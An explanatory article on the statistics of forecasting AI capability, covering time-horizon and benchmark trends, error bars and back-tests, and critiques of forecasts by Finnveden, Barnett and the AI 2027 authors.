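# How to make forecasts of AI capability more rigorous: error bars, data and task coverage

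## What does a forecast of AI capability consist of?

A forecast of AI capability is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do in the future, for example that a model will correctly answer nine in ten questions on a certain exam by next summer, or that an AI agent will finish a month-long programming job before 2030. Some forecasts rest on expert judgement. Many others are extrapolations, in which the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that measure AI progress, produce much of the data for these extrapolations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats extending their trends as a separate forecasting method.

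*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a small example of a forecast. It uses METR's data on ten of OpenAI's GPT models, released between February 2019 and November 2025. For each model, METR had estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with 80% probability. The paper takes the logarithms of those lengths, fits a straight line against release date by least squares (which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line), and extends the line to the end of 2030.

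That recipe contains a quantity (the 80% task length), an axis to plot it against (the date) and a curve (a straight line on a log scale, which means the length in hours grows exponentially). A complete forecast also needs a statement of uncertainty and a threshold, which is the value at which the forecaster will agree that the capability has arrived. Without a threshold, the line can't be used to predict a date.

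### The quantity

The quantity being forecast is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics, and a model's score is the share it gets right. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists other factors that can change the score even when the model stays the same: the version of the benchmark, the prompts, the scaffold (the software and tools around a model that let it act on a task), the computing budget for each answer, and the person or program that does the grading.

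Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would probably both score near the top.

Using time horizon as the unit partly avoids the problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on each task and then ran the models on the same tasks. METR fits a curve of success probability against task length to each model's successes and failures, and the 50% horizon is the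 length at which that curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people; AI agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. Time horizons have no upper limit, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably. METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that an update in November 2026 added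 far longer and more open-ended tasks.

### The axis

Release date is the easiest variable to plot capability against, because every model has one. But it is only a proxy for the money, chips, data and better methods that improve models, so the trend holds only while those keep growing as before.

Some forecasters therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) compared benchmark scores with compute over a 100,000-fold range and found a fairly smooth relation, consistent with an S-shaped curve. To predict a date from this relation, forecasters must also predict when developers will have a given amount of compute. And as Costa found, the training compute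 of closed models is often not public.

Loss is another possible axis. It is a model's average error at predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. On the usual measure, a model has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, if it always gives the correct next word a probability of one half, and ln 4, or 1.39, if that probability is one quarter. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. Suppose loss equals a constant times C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Loss tends to follow such formulas smoothly, but hardly anyone wants to forecast it for its own sake, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says it is unclear how general intelligence relates to measurable things such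 as loss and benchmark scores.

### The curve and the threshold

A score between 0 and 100% cannot follow a straight line for long. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 50% in a year. A line through those two points reaches 80% a year later and 110% the year after that. A logistic curve avoids the absurdity. It is S-shaped: it rises from a floor, is steepest in the middle and flattens out below a ceiling. Forecasters usually straighten it before fitting, by converting each score into log-odds:

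log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. A score of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and log-odds of −1.39, the natural logarithm of 0.25. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A score of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of +1.39. A straight line in log-odds becomes a logistic curve when converted back to percentages, so it stays between 0 and 100%.

| Year | Line through raw scores | Line through log-odds | The same, turned back into a score |
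|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 3 | 110% | 2.77 | 94.1% |
| 4 | 140% | 4.16 | 98.5% |

The two methods agree exactly at the yearly readings through year 2, so a forecaster who had only those three scores could not tell which line to trust.

Converting scores to log-odds changes which gains count as large. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, almost eighteen times as much. That weighting is reasonable if the last questions are the hardest, but less so if 1% of the questions have wrong answer keys, because differences near the top then mostly reflect how models fare on broken questions. Blind guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so the forecaster should first rescale the range from 25% to 100% to run from 0% to 100%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds. Costa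 considers log-odds a natural scale for bounded scores, but not the only correct one.

Time horizons have no upper bound, so a plain logarithm is enough, and a straight line on that scale means a fixed doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

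Given a slope, a forecaster can choose a threshold and calculate when the trend would reach it. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) mentions one month of work, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at about 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. Those doublings would take 46 months at seven months each, or 26 months at four months each. The choice of threshold deserves as much scrutiny as the slope, because a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours still fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

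### Intervals, calibration and back-tests

"Error bars" can mean either a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an estimated quantity, such as a slope or a model's true accuracy. For example, METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval concerns one model that already exists. A prediction interval should contain a future observation with a stated probability, so it also has to allow for the scatter of individual results. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that some writers call this a confidence interval too, so a reader has to check which is meant.

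The difference in width can be large. Suppose a trend line puts the time horizon of a typical new model, two years from now, at 10 hours. The line has a standard error of 0.3 doublings at that date, and single models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. The 95% confidence interval for the line is 1.96 × 0.3, or 0.59 doublings, either way: from 6.7 to 15 hours. For one particular new model the two uncertainties combine as √(0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.85, and the 95% prediction interval is 1.67 doublings either way, from 3.1 to 32 hours. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards nothing. The prediction interval would stop shrinking at 1.57 doublings, because models differ. (The interval is lopsided in hours, and rightly so: Chatfield explains that a prediction interval computed on logarithms keeps its stated probability after conversion back to the original unit.)

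A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the outcome. A single miss therefore proves little, and calibration can only be judged over a run of forecasts. Calibration has been poor even in fields much older than AI forecasting. The statistician Rob Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow* that, for one standard family of forecasting models, nominal 95% intervals may contain only 71% to 87% of later observations. Calibration alone is also not enough, because an interval from one minute to one century would nearly always contain the answer but would be too wide to be useful. Scoring rules for intervals therefore penalise width as well as misses.

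Collecting a run of forecasts and outcomes can take years, so forecasters use back-tests, in which they fit a method to earlier data only and score it on later data. For example, one could fit the line to every model released up to the end of 2024, write down intervals for the 2025 models and count how many landed inside. Chatfield describes a rolling version from 1971, in which the forecaster moves one observation at a time from the later data to the earlier data, refits and predicts again. Errors from such a test look more like real forecast errors than the distances between a curve and the data it was fitted to do. Choosing the curve after looking at the later data invalidates the test, so Costa wants the procedure fixed beforehand.

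### Four sources of error

According to Hyndman, prediction intervals are too narrow because they generally allow for random scatter but leave out uncertainty about the parameter estimates, the choice of model and whether the process behind the data will change. A similar division works for AI forecasts, with measurement error added at the top of the list.

Each score contains error because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks and a model makes a limited number of attempts at them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from well under half the estimate to more than four times it. A bad scaffold or a faulty answer key adds error that does not average out with repetition. If the mistake affects the latest models, where the extrapolation starts, the error carries forward into the forecast. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) makes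 the same point about economies, where a mismeasured starting state causes persistent forecast errors.

The fitted trend would have some error even if every score were perfect, because ten or thirty models give only a rough estimate of its slope. This error grows the further ahead the forecast is. If the slope is uncertain by 0.3 doublings a year, the forecast is uncertain by 0.3 doublings after one year and 1.5 doublings after five, which is a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

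A wrong choice of curve can cause larger errors than either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to time horizons and predicts a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's exponential keeps rising. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular plateau but a weaker reason to trust the exponential, since the early data can't rule out a later bend. Chatfield describes a case from economics in which ten models of the oil price, built on data up to 1980, gave intervals for the 1990 price, none of which contained the actual price.

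Last, the process that produced the trend may change, so that a curve that fit the past no longer applies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in development, though with much uncertainty. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2025 does not account for such a change. A shortage of chips or money could instead slow a trend.

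### What three improvements can reduce

Critics of quick extrapolations propose deriving error bars from a stated statistical model, collecting data systematically, and testing predictive accuracy on more tasks and in more domains.

Error bars quantify the error in the scores and in the fitted trend, but they do not make a forecast more accurate. Unlike a range drawn by eye, they let other people check the assumptions behind them. A forecaster can widen them to reflect uncertainty about which curve to fit by weighting several curves, an approach that Chatfield discusses, but this leaves out any curve that nobody thought of. The error bars account for a change in the underlying process only if the forecaster assumes something about how often trends break.

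Better data reduces error. More tasks and repeated runs make each score more precise. More models, with their compute and scaffolds recorded, make the estimated slope more precise and allow a comparison between axes. Data can also rule out curves, though slowly, because an exponential and an S-curve diverge only near the bend. More data does not correct a flaw that all the measurements share, and Costa warns that many measurements from one programme are not independent replications. Past data also cannot include a change that has not happened yet.

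Predictive tests catch mistakes that the interval formula leaves out, though they don't fix them. A back-test across a past turning point, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, can show how well a method works when the process changes. Tests in other domains can catch a trend that holds for programming but fails elsewhere. Time horizons do differ in level between domains. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its software and research tasks. Back-tests are limited by how little data there is. Time-horizon data begin in 2019, so a forecaster in 2026 can back-test a one-year forecast several times, but a back-test of a five-year forecast can draw on only the first two years of data.

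## What is weak about quick forecasts, and what can be said for them?

Few extrapolations of AI capability are old enough to compare with several later generations of models. One is Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which extrapolated the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 to much larger models that did not yet exist. The post is more careful than most work of its kind. Finnveden explained his choices, marked the ones he doubted, and returned twice to compare his curves with new models. The remaining weaknesses come mostly from the method itself.

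### Eight models and eleven kinds of task

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported scores for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. Finnveden used the models' scores in 11 task categories, including translation, arithmetic, reading comprehension and unscrambling words.

He plotted the scores against the logarithm of loss rather than model size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is far more text than a small model needs to make the best use of its compute, so the small models were better than they would otherwise have been, and a line through the eight sizes would have been too flat. He then used a scaling law from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI to work out how much compute a given loss would take. This method rests on an assumption he called crucial, that two models with the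 same loss should do equally well on the tasks, even if one is small and was trained on a lot of text and the other is large and was trained on little.

Before fitting anything, he rescaled each category so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the best possible score. Nobody knew the best possible scores, so he estimated them. Where the human score was known, he put the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, which researchers score by its overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, he guessed 55. Guesses like these can matter a good deal. If a model scores 40 on translation and the maximum is 50, the model has reached 80% of the maximum and needs another 0.81 in log-odds to reach 90%. If the maximum is 65, it has reached 62% and needs another 1.73, which is more than twice as far.

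Finnveden also had to decide how to weight the benchmarks in the average. OpenAI had weighted every benchmark equally, so arithmetic, with ten benchmarks, counted for more than the typical category, which had four or five. Arithmetic scores stayed near zero for the small models and then rose steeply, which made OpenAI's average curve bend sharply upwards at the end. Finnveden weighted each category equally, and most of the bend disappeared. He thought his weighting was better but "hardly ideal", because a single odd benchmark of SAT analogies now counted as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight benchmarks.

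He fitted a straight line and a logistic curve. He fixed the logistic curve's midpoint at 50% of the maximum because there were too few points beyond the bend to fit a more flexible S-curve. He expected the line to be too optimistic above 90% and the logistic curve to be, if anything, too pessimistic, but called this speculation. He drew no interval around either fit.

He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices, and that five or six orders would more likely than not be enough. Six orders is a thousand times more compute than three. He then used his judgement to lower the cost estimate, allowing for better software and cheaper chips, and settled on $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years.

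### An axis that moved

Finnveden did report one check that gives a minimum width for an interval on his compute figures. The Kaplan paper contains two sets of constants for the same scaling law, derived in slightly different ways. When he switched from one set to the other, his final compute estimates rose by a factor of 2 to 5. If the compute of leading models grows tenfold every two years, say, that factor moves a forecast date by 7 to 17 months. Finnveden was right to call the difference a lower bound on the uncertainty, because both sets came from the same paper.

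A bigger correction came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind published a new scaling law, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. Under the law that Finnveden had used, a model ten times larger needed about 5.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law it needs ten times as much. For his 2023 update he took over the Chinchilla formula for reducible loss, the part of a model's loss that more training can remove:

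reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of training tokens. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, which gives 0.042 for the first term and 0.192 for the second, a total of 0.234. Doubling either number would take the same compute, but doubling the parameters would cut the total by about 4% and doubling the tokens by about 14%. Developers who followed the older law had put too much of their compute into model size, so they could have reached the same loss with less compute than Finnveden's axis had shown.

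He had to estimate where each old model belonged on the new scale, because the two research groups had measured loss in ways that he found hard to compare. His two methods gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3 and about 4 for the smallest models. The horizontal positions of the points on the graph are therefore estimates, though they look exact.

The Chinchilla result made forecasts based on benchmark trends earlier, but it made forecasts based on brain size later. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI would arrive relied partly on an assumption about how many parameters it needs, which she based on a comparison with the human brain. If each parameter needs more text, training a model of that size takes more compute. Finnveden reran that part of her model with the new scaling law, and the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders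 of magnitude.

### What later models showed

Finnveden had fitted his curves to the GPT-3 data alone, so PaLM was their first real test. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), he found that PaLM's average score was right on the logistic trend. Its scores on common-sense reasoning and reading were also on trend. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE and below it on question answering, sentence completion and the Winograd tasks (which ask what a pronoun refers to).

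He didn't claim this as a success. The weights behind the average were arbitrary, and other weights would have put PaLM above or below the line. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and training data. The curves also assumed 2020 methods, whereas Google's researchers could use two more years of improvements. After allowing for those, he thought PaLM looked slightly disappointing.

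The last post in Finnveden's (2023) series added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. By then, developers were publishing less about their models. PaLM-2's size and training data were known only from a leak to CNBC, and Finnveden estimated its effective compute at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2's average score was close to the trend at both ends of that range, so a 3.6-fold difference in compute made no visible difference to whether the forecast looked right. For GPT-4, he had scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 was above the trend on school science questions, below it on WinoGrande and on a test of reading with arithmetic, and on it for everyday common sense, and its average was also on trend.

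Three times, then, the forecast was about right on average but off in both directions for individual categories. Averages over many tasks do seem easier to predict. In Epoch AI's back-test, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, the mean error on two large benchmarks was six percentage points for a tenfold increase in compute. But Finnveden's record is weaker evidence than it sounds. He gave no intervals, so nobody can say whether a given category missed by more than it should have. His forecast of near-perfect scores also depended on the top of the curves, where they were least certain. He read from one of his 2023 graphs that 90% was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three, so going from 90% to 95% would take about a hundred times more compute.

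### A straight line to human level

In October 2021 Matthew Barnett made a quicker forecast. He estimated when language models would predict English text about as well as anything can. He measured progress in entropy, here the average number of bits of surprise per character when a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, two raised to the entropy. A model with a perplexity of 20 per word is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

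Barnett took his threshold of 0.6 bits per character from the low end of the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950s estimate of the entropy of English, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.3. He collected record results on eight benchmarks, fitted a least-squares line to each set and noted when the line reached 0.6. He did this once with a data point for each new record and once with the standing record every 14 days.

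| Benchmark | One point per record | One point every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The two Penn Treebank rows use the same text, but their dates are ten years apart because one uses word-level scores and the other uses character-level scores. On Text8, entering the same records in a different way moved the date by three years. With one point per record, Barnett's summary figures were a median of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024.

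Barnett stated most of the problems himself. He had "blindly used linear regression", hadn't estimated the entropy of each benchmark's own text, and had relied on results that users submitted to a website. Some of the records came from models with extra training data and arguably should not count. He also said the result didn't represent his considered view. However, he tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 and found that they moved the dates by a few years at most.

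Straight lines fail here as they do with percentages, because they eventually drop below the true entropy of English, which no model can beat. Barnett's threshold lay close to that floor. The label "human level" is also doubtful. He acknowledged that a model which matched the true entropy of English would be superhuman at predicting text, and people can understand English well without being good at guessing the next character. Nobody can say what entropy a model must reach before it can run an office or break into a computer. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) later tried to connect prediction to practical ability in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They used scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need before a trained expert could no longer tell its behaviour on a task from a person's over a long stretch, and proposed this as a way to find an upper bound on the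 compute needed to automate the task.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Error bars alone would not have settled these doubts, as an argument over a more elaborate forecast shows. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario accompanied by a model of timelines. The model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. To produce intervals, the group drew uncertain parameters from probability distributions, ran the simulation many times and reported the spread of arrival dates. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, went through the code and argued that the spread left out some of the largest uncertainties.

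The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizons. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. One branch kept the doubling time constant. Another, to which the authors gave a weight of about 45%, made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65. If T is the first doubling time and each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the last, n doublings take

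T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

As n grows without limit, this approaches T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Every simulation in this branch used exactly 0.1 for a. The next table gives the time for the horizon to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years, the threshold that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, chose for a superhuman coder. It leaves out any speed-up from AI systems that help with AI research.

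| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

An interval that holds this number fixed is too narrow, and titotal was right to call the omission serious. Lifland had put a distribution on the number in an updated model before the critique appeared. titotal also objected that the model fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) answers that uncertainty there would change little. The formula supports this answer, because a starting value that is wrong by a factor of two adds or removes one doubling, which is 4.5 months at most.

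The sharper disagreement was about the shape of the curve. It reaches an infinite horizon after T/a months whatever the starting horizon, so a reader who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds still got 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. That is a sensible reading of their curve, and it makes the curve easier to test, since doublings should then get measurably faster as horizons lengthen.

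It doesn't show that the curve is right. The authors offered two arguments for the curve. First, an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible with finite compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Second, very long tasks draw mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does. Both arguments concern very long horizons. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and he judged the formula too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. The authors conceded that their original case was underdeveloped and that one argument in a footnote was wrong, but they still said they should have given the accelerating curve more than 45%.

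titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements to show how little the data could settle. Both fitted closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Their predicted dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The forecasters agreed entirely with this part of the critique.

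titotal also ran the model backwards. The model included a multiplier for how much AI systems speed up AI research, which stood at 1.1 at the start and rose to about 8.5 with the superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, it fell to about 0.6, as if AI assistance had then been slowing research down. The cause was a bug. Halfway through the simulation, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the speed-up above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. The fix alone moved the median arrival date back by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, though the authors admitted that this was luck, as they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

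The model's other method began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which the authors put the best human score at 1.5. They fitted a logistic curve to AI scores with a guessed ceiling of 2.0, and reported that using other ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that this whole range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never match the best human. The simulation also used dates that the forecasters chose after looking at the fitted curve, rather than the curve itself. The authors defended guessing the ceiling and using judgement to adjust the result, clarified the text, and largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose.

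The two sides continued to disagree about the model's complexity. titotal thought it had too many parameters for 11 data points. The authors answered that a factor left out of the model still has to be accounted for somewhere, usually through an unexplained adjustment, and that including it explicitly is more transparent. This is a good answer as long as the final interval also reflects the uncertainty about each added factor.

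Corrections by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones by the forecasters themselves, moved the median of the time-horizon method with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 and described changes of this size as normal in a young field. If such changes are normal, the original forecast should have given readers an interval that allowed for them.

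The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model merges the two methods and drops RE-Bench. It represents the automation of AI research in more detail, including diminishing returns to research effort. In the median estimate, each doubling of the time horizon now takes 8% less time than the one before. With the old starting values, the horizon would then become infinite after 56 months instead of 45. The new model's forecasts are later overall than the original model's, even though its authors give more weight to accelerating growth.

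### The case for extending the line anyway

titotal declined to offer a rival model, and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures authors accept the advice but doubt that it replaces a forecast. Somebody who is deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to assume something about how soon AI will change the profession, and a refusal to consider it amounts to assuming that the change is far off. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter either, because equal odds for each of the next thousand years would recommend quite different plans from a modest chance of upheaval within five.

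They think models combined with intuition do better than intuition alone. Lifland adds that his explicit models now seem to him far better than his earlier, more intuitive estimates, but he gives no accuracy scores for either.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, distinguishes zeroth-order forecasts, which assume that a quantity will stay about where it is, from first-order forecasts, which assume that it will keep changing at its measured rate. He argues that extending a measured rate beats judging what "feels reasonable". In METR's data, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A zeroth-order forecast for GPT-5, released five and a half months later, would also have been 15 minutes. A first-order forecast with METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives 26 minutes, which is what METR measured. With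 the 4.5-month doubling time assumed in the AI 2027 model, it gives 35 minutes. One case proves little, but this one shows that a first-order forecast depends on the period over which one measures the rate.

Another advantage of explicit forecasts, even inaccurate ones, is that critics can check how they were made, which they can't do with an unexplained judgement. titotal could find the bug in the research multiplier because the code was public, and Finnveden could test his curves on PaLM because he had written down how he drew them.

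Many of the faults in these forecasts have a known repair:

- If an influential parameter has no uncertainty, give it a distribution, and vary it on its own to see how far the date moves.
- If one curve has been chosen without support, fit several and report the spread, as a later re-analysis of METR's data did with four trend shapes.
- Repeat the fit with different ceilings and weights, including values that would make the forecast fail, such as a RE-Bench ceiling below the best human score.
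- Run the model backwards before publishing it, and draw any public chart from the model itself. The curve in the AI 2027 scenario's best-known chart did not come from its simulation.
- Where loss or training compute is unpublished, carry the range of estimates through to the result. Developers could remove this problem by publishing the figures.

Others will remain however careful the forecaster is:

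- Data that stop before a bend cannot show where the bend will be.
- A scaling law may give way to a better one, as happened with Chinchilla, and nobody can put the size of such a discovery into a formula in advance.
- The step from a score to "human level" or "superhuman coder" stays a matter of judgement until systems exist on which someone can test it.

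## How uncertain is one measurement of what a model can do?

Finnveden and Barnett treated each benchmark score as exact in their fits. A different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and before fitting a curve, a forecaster can estimate how much the score would vary.

### Which tasks, and which answers

Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent of each other, the standard error of its score is

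√(p(1 − p)/n)

For independent tasks scored pass or fail, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. With p at 0.8 and n at 200, the standard error is 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

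*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. A model's score can differ from its accuracy on that population because the sample happens to contain unusually easy or hard questions. It can also differ because the model's answers vary, and it may solve a question on one attempt but fail it on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the error from varying answers.

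Miller considers a case where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Differences between questions contribute a variance of 1/12, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6 divided by the number of attempts per question. For a test of 200 questions, the standard errors are as follows.

| Attempts per question | Error for the whole population of questions | Error for these 200 questions only |
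|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 0 |

The right-hand column is for readers who care only about the model's performance on this one test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), an announcement from the US standards institute, calls this benchmark accuracy, and calls accuracy on the wider population generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The narrower interval is enough for forecasting next year's top score on a named benchmark, but forecasting what models will be able to do requires the wider one.

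Even the wider interval assumes that benchmark tasks are drawn at random, and nobody draws them that way. METR enlarged its time-horizon suite in January without a rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones (METR, 2026).

Miller advises against trying to remove this luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. In one of his examples, a true/false test, a model at temperature zero always answers a question correctly if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always incorrectly if its chance was below. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the earlier total variance from one random answer per question, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

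### Tasks that come in families

Benchmark builders often write tasks in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one code repository. A model that solves one task in a group will probably solve the others too, so each further task adds less information than a fresh one would. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if tasks in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the result on one task settles the results on the rest. With m tasks in each group, the standard error grows by a factor of

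√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 200 tasks above form 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within families. The standard error rises by a factor of √3, or 1.73, from 2.8 to 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 70% to 90%. The 200 tasks contain about as much information as 67 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would contain only as much as 40.

Miller computed both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the correlation, calculated from the formula by assuming that all groups are the same size.

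| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Error ignoring groups | Error allowing for groups | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

DROP has nearly four times as many questions as MGSM, but once the groups are taken into account its error is only slightly smaller.

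*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the formula predicts the scatter of real scores. One experiment ran a small open model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template yields many variants. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points on ten variants each of ten templates. Using a correlation of 0.74, estimated from other questions, the simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would increase by a factor of 2.77. On the questions held back for the test, the factor was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template samples used up a large part of a limited pool, so their scores varied less than they would have with independent draws. A formula that allowed for this predicted 3.49.

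The correlation was far lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Among 129 AI systems, the repository a task came from typically accounted for only 3 or 4% of the variation in results. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points with 40 tasks chosen at random and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one benchmark applies to another.

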